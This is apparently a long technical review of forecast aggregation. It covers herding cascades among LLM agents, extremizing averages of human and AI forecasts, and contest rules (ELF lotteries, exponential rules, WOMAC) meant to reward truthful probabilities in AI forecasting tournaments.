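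The first two forecasters get "yes" clues and say "yes". The third gets a "no" clue, which cancels out one of the earlier clues and leaves a 70% chance that the event will happen, so the third also says "yes". The fourth learns nothing from this answer, because the third would have said "yes" with either clue. The fourth is in the same position and says "yes" too, as does everyone who follows. Economists call this an information cascade, and the theory goes back to two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

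If the first two clues differ, they cancel out and the next two forecasters start afresh (assuming that a forecaster who sees even odds follows their own clue). A cascade is wrong if the first matching pair of clues is wrong:

Chance of a wrong cascade = 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) = 16%

Adding forecasters doesn't lower this figure. If 101 forecasters pooled their clues instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

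The forecasters in this example fail to pass on their private information because a bare "yes" doesn't show which clue each one saw. This happens even though none of them has a reputation to protect or moves further toward the consensus than the evidence warrants. If they published probabilities, the first would report 70%, the second 84% and the third 70%, and the fourth could see that the third clue had been a "no". Contests that publish exact probabilities are therefore less exposed to cascades, as long as the reports are honest.

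### Herding among language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when they see one another's choices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. Each AI agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The experimenters used 13 models and 168,480 agents.

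For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without information about the other agents, which measured each song's appeal to that model. The experimenters also created 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents, who acted one after another and saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Half of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other half listed the most recommended songs first. Every world started with no recommendations, so any differences between worlds of the same kind had to develop as the agents made their choices.

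| | Random order | Most recommended first |
|---|---|---|
| Models' average departure from independent choices, compared with people's | about 9 times | about 4 times |
| Models whose worlds differed from one another more than people's did | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Models for which the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Early luck therefore decided much of what became popular. Among people, popularity later moved back toward the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, it sometimes moved toward that appeal and sometimes away from it, and the average change was close to zero when the most recommended songs came first. Hashemi and colleagues point out that a longer experiment might still have shown a correction.

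More capable models followed the crowd less. When the most recommended songs came first, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and how far it departed from independent choices was −0.85. GPT-5 departed about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, departed more than eight times as far. The cascades may therefore be a smaller problem among the newest models, even though those models' errors may be more strongly correlated to begin with.

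The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to the songs and chose how many to try, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. The task also differs from forecasting in that a song has no correct rating, nobody rewarded the agents for accuracy, and a recommendation is closer to a "yes" than to a probability. Models that were shown a market price in ForecastBench tended to stray too far from it rather than follow it too closely.

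The number of peers an agent can see also affects how readily it copies them. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated social networks in which agents decided whether to share a post. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. Herding in a test with a handful of visible rivals may therefore be a poor predictor of herding in a tournament with hundreds.

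### Contact through the people who build bots

A bot's forecasts can become more like its rivals' even if the bot never sees them, because its builder sees them. Two of the builders whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed said they read the comments that other bots post with their forecasts, and one of the two took ideas from rivals' outputs.

Some builders also use the crowd to decide which forecasts to check. One told interviewers that he mostly looks at answers that differ greatly from the community prediction and asks whether his bot is "being very smart or very dumb". This is a sensible way to find bugs, but a builder who corrects only unusual forecasts will remove some that were right and will never notice the errors the bot shares with the crowd. Over several seasons, this could make bots' forecasts more similar without any builder intending it.

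Several builders had their bots start from the community prediction until the organiser removed bots' access to it, partly to test them on questions where no consensus was available. Others start from Kalshi or Polymarket prices when they can find a similar question.

### Whether AI errors have spread to people

Human forecasters can consult the same models, so human crowds could adopt the models' errors. Spiro tested for this with 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The test measures whether the crowd's forecast moved toward the models' forecasts between just before that month and three months later.

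It did, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models may both have been moving toward the truth as news came in, so Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

Change in crowd forecast = constant + a × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + b × (models' forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

The estimate of b was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073), which is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). At that estimate, a crowd 20 points below the models would move about half a point toward them. The data are consistent with anything from a small move away to a move of 1.5 points toward them. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

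Even a larger test of this period would reveal little about the present. Few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT in its first three months, and the models in the regression came out after the one available then. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and at the time they were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. One of the builders in Dhawka and colleagues' study believes that AI-generated forecasts have since affected the community prediction so much that it is no longer a reliable yardstick, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

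People's biases may have influenced the models more than the models influenced people. Spiro compared the average errors of people and models in five subject areas, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which would make sense if the models had learned people's biases from their writing. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. With only five subject areas, neither correlation is statistically significant, nor is the difference between them. If models did inherit human biases, adding AI forecasts to a human crowd would correct fewer of its errors than the models' accuracy suggests.

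### Data that would separate the explanations

Published forecasts alone cannot show whether forecasts cluster because of shared error, copying or herding. Tests for herding among human analysts ran into the same problem. An organiser could learn much more by having every bot forecast each question twice. The first forecast would be sealed. The organiser would then show the bots the crowd forecast on a randomly chosen half of the questions, and every bot would forecast all the questions again. The half without a crowd forecast would show how much forecasts change because time has passed or the bot has run again.

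Suppose a bot's sealed forecast is 50%, the crowd's is 70%, and the bot's record justifies moving 60% of the way toward the crowd.

| Explanation | Sealed forecasts | Forecast after seeing the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error only | Errors already correlated | About 62%, as the record justifies |
| Copying | Errors may or may not be correlated | 70%, whatever the sealed forecast was |
| Herding | Errors may or may not be correlated | Between 62% and 70%, for example 67% |

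To find out where the shared error comes from, a researcher could give different models the same articles and give one model different articles. Several causes can occur together, and this design would measure how much each contributes. It would not show whether a model herds in order to look sensible, since the model might simply give the crowd's forecast too much weight. To test that, the researcher would also have to vary the reward or the audience.

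Such a test needs many questions. If the crowd forecast raised the error correlation between two bots from 0.5 to 0.6, detecting the difference would take about 750 questions with the forecast and 750 without it, or five FutureEval seasons in total. Combining many pairs of bots would shorten this, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs are scored on the same outcomes.

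Existing records may allow an easier test. If herding or copying was common, the errors of bots that relied on the community prediction should have become less alike after the organiser disabled it. Builders also changed models during that period, so the comparison would need a control group of bots that never used the community prediction.

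## What strategic and correlated reports do to extremized averages

People who collect forecasts from a group usually want a single probability, so they average the reports. An average of honest forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, so many aggregators extremize it by moving it toward 0% or 100%. The right adjustment depends on how much evidence the forecasters share and whether they report what they believe, and aggregators can rarely determine either from the reports alone.

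### Why an average of honest forecasts is too cautious

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) illustrates the problem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one flip, and neither sees the other's. A forecaster who sees heads should estimate the coin's chance of heads at 2/3. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would estimate 3/4.

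Both forecasters are right given what they saw, but averaging does not add their evidence together. The correct answer is higher than either forecast, so no weighted average can reach it. Satopää et al. (2014) note that aggregates often predict better when they can go outside the range of the individual forecasts.

In 2014, Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. One is that forecasters should allow for useful information that others have and they lack. This makes each forecaster cautious, and the average keeps that caution even though the group has more information than any one member.

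The other reason is that forecasts near the ends of the scale have more room to err toward the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 98%, and forecasters are equally likely to err by five points in either direction. Half report 93% and the others report 100%, the maximum, so the average is 96.5%. Taking the median largely avoids this problem, but it does not pool separate evidence any better than the mean.

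Research by the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government forecasting tournament, supports extremizing human forecasts. Satopää et al. cite a 2014 study by Mellers and colleagues in which extremizing improved average forecasts of international events. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities for 261 events. In both seasons of the experiment, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. This fits the theory, because traders with new evidence can push a price beyond what anyone believed before. However, markets also differ from polls in other ways.

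### Choosing the factor

Aggregators usually extremize on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The formula multiplies the average by a factor a:

Extremized log-odds = a × average log-odds

A factor above 1 pushes the forecast away from 50%, and a factor below 1 pulls it toward 50%. With a = √3, or about 1.73, an average of 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities already pushes the forecast slightly away from 50% when forecasters disagree. Forecasts of 60% and 90% average 75% as probabilities but 79% as log-odds.

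A simple model shows how the right factor depends on shared evidence. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and n honest forecasters receive equally informative evidence with normally distributed noise. If the noise in any two forecasters' evidence has a correlation of ρ, the right factor is:

a = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the formula for the effective number of independent forecasters, so if ten forecasters provide as much information as two independent ones, the extremizing factor is 2. The table applies the formula to ten forecasters whose average is 70%.

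| Correlation of noise in the evidence | Right factor | Correct combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

A factor of √3 is right when the correlation is about 0.53. Ten copies of one well-calibrated model that read the same articles belong in the bottom row. Extremizing their forecast from 70% to 81% raises the expected Brier score by 0.013. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, but that figure can't be used directly in the formula because it partly reflects chance in the outcomes.

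Neyman and Roughgarden looked for an extremizing factor that works reasonably well when the aggregator does not know how much the forecasters' information overlaps. They studied forecasts of quantities and assumed, roughly, that each extra piece of information adds less than the one before. Their recommended factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3 as the group grows.

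The recommended factor is a compromise between cases where forecasters have identical information and cases where their information is independent. If ten forecasters have identical information, a plain average captures all the available improvement over the starting estimate, while the recommended factor captures only 61% of it. In one of the paper's examples with independent information, the plain average captures 19% and the recommended factor captures 30%. A factor of 10 would capture all the improvement in that example, but with identical information it would be far worse than keeping the starting estimate.

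AI developers use √3 in the log-odds formula, but they borrowed it from Neyman and Roughgarden, who analysed a different formula. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula moves the average away from the prior, the estimate before anyone has evidence, whereas the log-odds formula moves it away from 50%. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time and the forecasters average 30%. Their evidence has raised the probability, so Neyman and Roughgarden's formula with a factor of √3 raises it further, to 45%, while the log-odds formula with the same factor lowers it to 19%. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not apply to the log-odds formula, where √3 has no special justification.

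Many aggregators choose the factor from past results instead. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, cautions that this gives the aggregator an extra number to adjust. A factor may fit one set of questions by luck, or because the forecasters who answered them differ from the next group. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) asks when aggregators should make an average less extreme.

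### How strategy changes the correction

Strategic reports can need a different factor even when the forecasters' evidence is the same. The reports in every row of this table average 70%, so a factor of √3 always gives 81%. In all but the first and last rows, the forecasters have the same evidence and their beliefs are well calibrated.

| Why the reports average 70% | Correct combined forecast | Factor needed |
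|---|---|---|
| Ten honest forecasters whose evidence has a correlation of 0.5 | 82% | 1.8 |
| Ten honest copies of one model | 70% | 1 |
| Contestants who believed 62% and exaggerated | 62% | 0.6 |
| Forecasters who believed 90% and hedged halfway toward rivals at 50% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Forecasters who believed 50% and hedged halfway toward rivals at 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Forecasters who believed 80% and herded a third of the way toward a public estimate of 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
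| Forecasters with separate evidence who all copied one report of 70% | Unknown | None works |

If contestants exaggerate by multiplying the log-odds they believe by g, and a is the right extremizing factor for honest reports, the right factor for their reports is a/g. For example, contestants who believe 70% and report 81% have a g of √3. If they hold separate evidence and a is also √3, the plain average of their reports is already correct. Extremizing that average by √3 gives 93% and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.013. If they all started from the same evidence, the correct forecast is 70%, and the same extremizing worsens the expected score by 0.039.

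Exaggeration can move reports toward 50% as well as toward 0% or 100%. Under Metaculus's squared prizes, a forecaster who believes 70% when the crowd is at 90% gains by reporting a little less than 70%. Extremizing would then partly undo the exaggeration by accident.

In the most crowded contests, the choice of average matters more than the extremizing factor. In Frongillo and colleagues' model, about 70 of 100 contestants report 100% for an event with a 70% chance, and the rest report 0%. The plain average is 70%, which is correct, even though each report is useless on its own. The median is 100%. The average of the log-odds is undefined when reports include both 0% and 100%. If the organiser limits reports to between 0.1% and 99.9%, averaging log-odds gives 94% before any extremizing.

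**Strategic hedging.** A hedging forecaster moves toward the rivals' reports, so the correction has to move the report away from those rivals, which is not always away from 50%. If the forecaster reports the midpoint between belief and rivals, the aggregator can recover the belief:

Belief = 2 × report − rivals' report

A report of 70% therefore means a belief of 90% when the rivals are at 50%, and a belief of 50% when they are at 90%. Extremizing moves the report toward that belief in the first case and away from it in the second. The aggregator should also correct only the forecasters who hedge, mostly those who expect to finish ahead, because applying the same correction to everyone would distort the rivals' honest reports.

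The right correction for herding depends on what the forecasters herd toward. If they all shade their reports toward a public estimate, the average moves toward that estimate, and the aggregator should move the average back. In the table's example, the reports are 20 points above the public estimate instead of 30, so the aggregator should multiply the 20-point distance by 1.5.

If forecasters instead herd toward the group's average, that average does not change. Suppose five forecasters believe 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and each moves halfway toward the average. Their reports are 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, which still average 70%. An aggregator who mistook the closer agreement for stronger evidence and extremized more would introduce an error that the herding had not caused.

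Complete copying is worse, because the reports no longer contain the copiers' evidence. Suppose ten forecasters each get a separate clue that is right 70% of the time, about an event that starts at 50%. The first forecaster's clue points to "yes", so they report 70%, and the other nine copy that number. If all nine of their clues also pointed to "yes", the correct combined forecast would be 99.98%. If three pointed to "yes" and six to "no", it would be 16%. The reports are identical either way, so no extremizing factor can be right in both cases. The aggregator can avoid overconfidence by counting the ten reports as one, but it can recover the lost evidence only from forecasts made before the forecasters saw one another's.

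### Tests on AI forecasters

The strongest result in favour of extremizing AI forecasts comes from *AIA Forecaster*, a November 2025 report from Bridgewater AIA Labs. In that system, several agents research a question separately, and the developers combine and correct their forecasts. One of the corrections they tested on ForecastBench questions was Platt scaling, which rescales the log-odds of a forecast:

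Corrected log-odds = α × log-odds of the forecast + β

Developers normally fit α and β to past outcomes. The Bridgewater team mainly used α = √3 and β = 0. With these values, Platt scaling is the same as extremizing, except that the team applied it to the average probability instead of the average log-odds.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Extremized average log-odds, factor √3 | 0.1085 |
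| Platt scaling, factor √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted to other questions in the same test | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted to an older benchmark | 0.1104 |

Platt scaling with the fixed factor improved the score by about 6%. Fitting it to an older set of questions helped less, perhaps because forecasts on those questions needed a different correction. Forecasts of 20% to 40% and of 60% to 80% improved most.

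The Bridgewater team attributes the gain to AI underconfidence. It describes models that answer 60% when the evidence supports about 85%, and suspects that training on human feedback makes them hedge toward 50%. This hedging is not a response to rivals. Moving 60% to 85% would take an extremizing factor of more than 4, whereas a factor of √3 moves it only to 67%.

But the agents search separately, so each may find different evidence, and an average of perfectly calibrated agents would then also benefit from extremizing. The result therefore does not prove that the underlying model is underconfident. Superforecasters' combined forecasts needed a similar correction. The best-scoring factor was 1.72 for them and 2.27 for the AI system, though the team chose both after the outcomes were known.

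A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), a team that included one of the report's authors, applied Platt scaling with the same fixed factor to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with a search tool. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, they report that this worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, but they do not report whether the difference is statistically significant.

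The two results seem to involve different kinds of forecast, which makes them easier to reconcile. Yuan and colleagues describe correcting an ensemble mean, but the 0.1517 they report is the score for single runs of the forecaster, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. A single run can be far from 50% partly by chance, and extremizing magnifies that error. Averaging ten runs first removes much of that error.

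Their consistency tests show how noisy the single runs were. They asked the forecaster for the probability of each event and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. The two answers should sum to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs cut the squared discrepancy by 76%, while Platt scaling, which extremized the forecasts, raised it by 61%. For example, answers of 70% and 40% sum to 110%, but extremizing changes them to 81% and 33%, which sum to 114%.

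The same extremizing factor could therefore improve an average of ten runs but worsen a single run of the same model. Yuan and colleagues do not report how the factor affects their ten-run mean, which would be the fairest comparison with the earlier result. The studies also used different models and questions. The prompt for GPT-5.1 included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence. One might have expected this to make its forecasts more cautious and extremizing more useful.

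*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that the benefit of Platt scaling depends on the model and on whether it is given the crowd forecast. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model was given the crowd forecast and by 1.48 when it was not. A crowd forecast is usually well calibrated already, so forecasts that start from it need less correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no statistically clear gain.

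The best correction may also vary by question source, even for one system. When the correction for Kimi K2.5 included a separate adjustment for each source, such as a prediction market or a database of share prices, the gains rose to 0.98 and 1.80 points. These adjustments shift forecasts up or down, so the larger gains are better evidence of differences in the model's bias between sources than of differences in its underconfidence. Either way, a single factor for all questions would leave some of the error uncorrected.

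Other research describes AI forecasters as overconfident, so it isn't safe to assume that they are generally underconfident. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, cite three earlier studies for the view that models' stated probabilities are often too extreme. Douven's average of 15 models did worse than always reporting 50%, so pushing it further from 50% would have made it even worse. Training can also make a model overconfident, as standard GRPO does when the reward is a proper score.

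Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to correct each forecast after reading the question, which avoids applying the same factor to every forecast. They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. On 1,614 later questions, it generally did better than standard corrections such as Platt scaling. It can adjust for differences between topics, but it cannot detect a strategic motive that isn't evident from the question or the forecast.

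### When the minority has the better evidence

Extremizing an average helps only if the average is on the right side of 50%. One question in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. Five runs of the same system averaged 57%. One run had noticed that the site used static map images, which can take years to update, and reported 28%. The site did not display the name by the deadline. Extremizing the average with a factor of √3 would have raised it to 62% and worsened the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.38.

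The other four runs had missed the same fact, so their agreement was not four separate reasons to expect "yes". An aggregator could have seen this from the reasoning, but not from the five probabilities alone.

Some systems now use the reasoning behind forecasts when they combine them. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervising agent looks for disagreements, runs further searches to resolve them, and replaces the simple average only when it is highly confident in the change. This gave a Brier score of 0.1125, compared with 0.1199 for a randomly chosen single forecast. But in preliminary tests for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a similar method did worse than a simple average.

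Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise each forecast after reading the reasoning behind it and behind forecasts on related questions. The revised forecasts scored 0.1375, compared with 0.1476 when the model saw the probabilities without the reasoning. Averaging ten runs scored 0.1417, which is worse than 0.1375, but the difference is not statistically significant. The reasoning probably contains information that the probabilities lack, though it is not yet clear that using it is better than averaging more runs.

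### When competition improves the average

Exaggeration can make the simple average of forecasts more accurate, even though it makes the individual forecasts less accurate. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) analyse a contest in which the forecaster closest to the true value of a quantity wins a prize. Each forecaster receives one shared signal and one private signal. Forecasters put too much weight on their private signals, and their average is more accurate than the average of honest forecasts.

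Honest forecasters each give the shared signal the right weight for a single forecast. Averaging cancels errors in the private signals but not the error in the shared one, so the average relies on the shared signal too much. Exaggeration shifts weight toward the private signals and partly corrects the overreliance.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas for a large contest show roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a public estimate and each private signal are equally precise. An honest forecaster then gives the private signal a weight of 0.5, and a contestant gives it 0.62. If the public estimate alone has an expected squared error of 100, an honest forecast has an error of 50 and a contest forecast has an error of 53. The table shows the errors for averages of ten forecasts, keeping those weights fixed.

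| Correlation between private signals' errors | Average of honest forecasts | Average of contest forecasts | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | 18.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| 0.8 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

When private signals are independent, competition makes each forecast 6% worse but the average a third better. An aggregator who knows the public estimate and the weights can get the best possible combination from either honest or contest forecasts, by multiplying the average's distance from the public estimate by 1.8 for honest forecasts or 1.5 for contest forecasts. Competition therefore helps most when the aggregator takes a simple average without this correction.

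Competition can still improve the average when AI models share most of their information, provided that the shared part is a common estimate and their remaining private signals are independent. The improvement can be substantial even when those signals are weak. With private signals only a quarter as precise as the public estimate, competition lowers the error of the ten-forecast average from 66 to 43. In the table, the benefit disappears when the private signals' errors are correlated, for example because several bots found the same misleading article. Above a correlation of about 0.77, a fixed amount of exaggeration makes the average worse.

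In the 2013 model, as forecasters' private signals become more correlated, they start to choose their reports partly at random instead of exaggerating by a fixed amount. Their average is still more accurate than the average of honest reports. Copies of an AI model may not randomize like this. When copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played the Minority Game, they behaved as if they were following one rule, even though they would have done better by choosing differently from one another.

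The result also requires forecasters to exaggerate their private evidence. A bot can do this only if it or its developer can distinguish private evidence from evidence that rivals already have. If training makes a model push every forecast toward 0% or 100%, the model exaggerates shared evidence as much as private evidence, and averaging many such forecasts does not cancel the error. The conditions are most likely to hold for bots whose developers have added sources that rivals lack, and least likely for copies of one model that use the same prompt and news service.

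## Contest rules meant to reward truthful probabilities

Organisers can choose rules under which a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting. But every design proposed so far has a drawback, and the ones with the strongest proofs need far more questions than AI tournaments include.

### Paying every forecaster

The simplest design pays everyone in proportion to a proper score, for example one dollar times (1 − Brier score) for each question. Rank doesn't affect payment, so a forecaster that wants to earn as much as possible reports what it believes.

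If a contest pays by a proper scoring rule, the payment has to rise linearly with the score to keep truthful reporting the best strategy. ForecastBench's Brier Index would be a bad basis for paying on single questions, because on one question it equals 100 × (1 − |r − o|), where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect 58 points from reporting 70% and 70 points from reporting 100%.

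Contests should also pay forecasters for each question and add up the payments, instead of basing pay on an average. Sempere and Lawsen point out that using an average rewards forecasters for skipping hard questions.

Such a scheme is expensive and barely rewards skill. Suppose 274 bots, the number in the summer 2026 tournament, each answer 300 questions for up to a dollar per question. A bot with an average Brier score of 0.15 earns $255, one with 0.16 earns $252, and one that reports 50% every time earns $225. The organiser pays about $70,000, and a developer who enters the same bot twice is paid twice. Deducting 75 cents per question would stop the payments for reporting 50%, but the worst bots would then owe the organiser money. If the organiser waived those debts, bots could gamble without risking any money.

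Witkowski and colleagues note that payments of this kind are rare outside laboratories. A single large prize attracts more attention, as the million-dollar Netflix Prize did, and is simpler to administer and sometimes easier legally. Some organisers also want to identify one person or system to hire.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking one winner can make an honest report strictly the best choice in every situation. Given the rivals' reports, each report a forecaster might submit wins for some combinations of outcomes and loses for the rest. There are finitely many ways to divide the combinations into wins and losses but infinitely many possible beliefs, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of those reports has the same chance of winning if they submit another.

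Their solution, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), draws the winner at random and gives better forecasts a better chance. For one event and n forecasters, with each score equal to 1 minus the Brier score:

Chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The chances always sum to 1. For two forecasters who report 80% and 60%, they are:

| | Score for 80% | Score for 60% | Chance that 80% wins | Chance that 60% wins |
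|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.96 | 0.84 | 56% | 44% |
| Event does not happen | 0.36 | 0.64 | 36% | 64% |

If the first forecaster believes 80%, it expects to win with probability 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 36% = 52%. Reporting 100% would lower this to 50%. In general, a forecaster that believes p but reports r lowers its chance of winning by (r − p)²/n, so honesty is best whatever its rivals do. In the ordinary contest between forecasters who believe 80% and 90%, raising the first one's report from 80% to 91% increased its chance of winning from 20% to 80%. Under ELF, the same change lowers it from 50.5% to 49.9%.

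Subtracting the rivals' average is essential to keeping reports truthful. An organiser could instead divide each score by the sum of all the scores, which also gives chances of winning that sum to 1. But the scores in the table sum to 1.8 if the event happens and only 1.0 if it does not, so each point would add more to a forecaster's chance of winning if the event does not happen. Against a rival at 60%, a forecaster who believes 80% would therefore do best to report about 70%.

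Subtraction also keeps ELF truthful when rivals know more than the forecaster. Suppose a rule instead multiplied a forecaster's score by a rival's reported probability, and the rival always knew the outcome. The multiplier would be zero whenever the event did not happen, so the forecaster's score would count only when it did, and the best report would be 100% regardless of belief. Witkowski and colleagues show that some earlier designs have a milder form of this flaw.

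### One draw or many

ELF has two versions for contests with many events. The first averages each forecaster's chances of winning over all the events, then draws one winner using those averages. Forecasters do best by reporting truthfully, however the events are related. But with n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time.

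The second version runs a separate lottery for each event, and the forecaster who wins the most lotteries takes the prize. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this version is truthful if forecasters care only about the prize and believe that information about one event is irrelevant to the others. The score must also be bounded, like the Brier score. Under mild technical conditions, no truthful contest can consistently favour forecasters who are more accurate by the log score, which is unbounded.

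The second version's guarantee fails when questions are linked. In Paleka and colleagues' coin example, one forecaster honestly reports 50% and two gamblers bet on opposite results. Over a long series of lotteries, the gambler who guessed right wins slightly more of them than the honest forecaster and almost always takes the prize. Each gambler therefore has about a 50% chance of the prize, and the honest forecaster has almost none. A single draw restores the incentive to be honest, but it awards the prize almost at random, with a 34.3% chance for the honest forecaster and 32.9% for each gambler.

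ELF's proof also assumes that forecasters care only about the prize. If an organiser awarded the money by lottery but still published a ranking by Brier score, a developer who valued publicity would still have the same reasons to exaggerate or hedge. The organiser could instead rank forecasters by lotteries won, which Witkowski and colleagues say still rewards truthful forecasts.

### A softer choice of winner

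Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, show why holding a lottery for each event is a slow way to find the best forecaster. In their example, one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are always completely wrong, over 100 events. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, so it wins two on average. The others average about one win each, but at least one of them will probably win four or more by luck. The perfect forecaster therefore takes the prize less than a tenth of the time.

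Their alternative adds up everyone's scores and then chooses the winner at random, with chances that rise exponentially with the total:

Chance of winning = exp(η × own total) ÷ sum of exp(η × total) over all contestants

The organiser sets η. A small η makes the choice of winner less sensitive to the scores, so a lucky gamble gains little. Frongillo and colleagues prove that when η is below one quarter, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. With η = 0.0025, no sensible forecaster misreports by more than one percentage point. A related version adds random noise to each forecaster's total score and picks the highest, with similar guarantees.

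These results assume independent events and forecasters whose beliefs would not change if they saw a rival's report, a stronger assumption than ELF needs. Honesty is only approximately best, so forecasters may still spend effort modelling their rivals. A smaller η reduces the benefit of doing so but requires more events.

The number of events needed to find a good forecaster grows roughly as n log n for ELF and as log n for the exponential rule. These rates omit the constants in the proofs, which are large. The table applies the formulas to an organiser who wants a 95% chance of a winner whose mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

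| Contestants | ELF, most lottery wins | Exponential rule | Highest total score, if everyone were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 events | 120,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 440,000 | 170,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 5,600,000 | 210,000 | 2,000 |

These numbers of events are enough to guarantee the result, but fewer may be enough in practice. ELF has the better guarantee when there are fewer than about 40 contestants. A margin of 0.1 is very loose, though, because a forecaster who is off by 30 percentage points on every question is still within 0.1 of a perfect one. The spring 2026 bot tournament had 297 scored questions, and the gaps between its leading bots were much smaller than 0.1.

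At that scale, the exponential rule picks the winner almost at random. Suppose two bots answer 300 questions and their average Brier scores differ by 0.02. With η = 0.0025, the better bot wins 50.4% of the time. Raising η to 0.025 increases this to 54%, but the proof then allows misreports of up to 10 points.

An organisation that needs a steady supply of forecasts can use the rule repeatedly, drawing one forecaster to rely on for each new question. Frongillo and colleagues show that the organisation's average extra loss, relative to the best forecaster's true beliefs, shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows. With ten forecasters, the guarantee limits this extra loss to 0.03 Brier points per question after 100,000 questions. A company that buys many automated forecasts might ask that many questions, but a tournament would not.

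### Scoring against a better estimate of the truth

Both lotteries preserve the incentive to forecast honestly by adding randomness, which organisers dislike. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has used either design. Their method, "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd" (WOMAC), tries to remove randomness instead. It replaces the yes-or-no outcome, which is a noisy guide to whether a forecast was good, with an estimate of the true probability.

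To score a forecaster on a question, the organiser ranks the other forecasters by their accuracy on the other questions. The organiser then averages the forecasts that the best of them, typically the top 5%, gave for the question being scored. The score is the squared distance between the forecaster's own forecast and this average, and the lowest total across all questions wins.

Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens after one forecaster reported 6% and another reported 30%. Their Brier scores are 0.88 and 0.49, and lower is better, so the worse forecast wins. If the best peers averaged 4%, WOMAC would score both forecasts against that average, giving 0.0004 and 0.0676, and rank the better forecast first.

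Srinivasan and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about an ideal contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under certain conditions, even though only the forecaster closest to the truth wins. The theorem assumes that each forecaster considers its own belief the most likely location of the truth, and locations farther away in any direction less likely. It also assumes that rivals' errors are equally likely in every direction around the truth. A forecaster that moves away from its honest report therefore gains some chance of being closest when the truth lies in that direction, but loses more when the truth lies on the other side.

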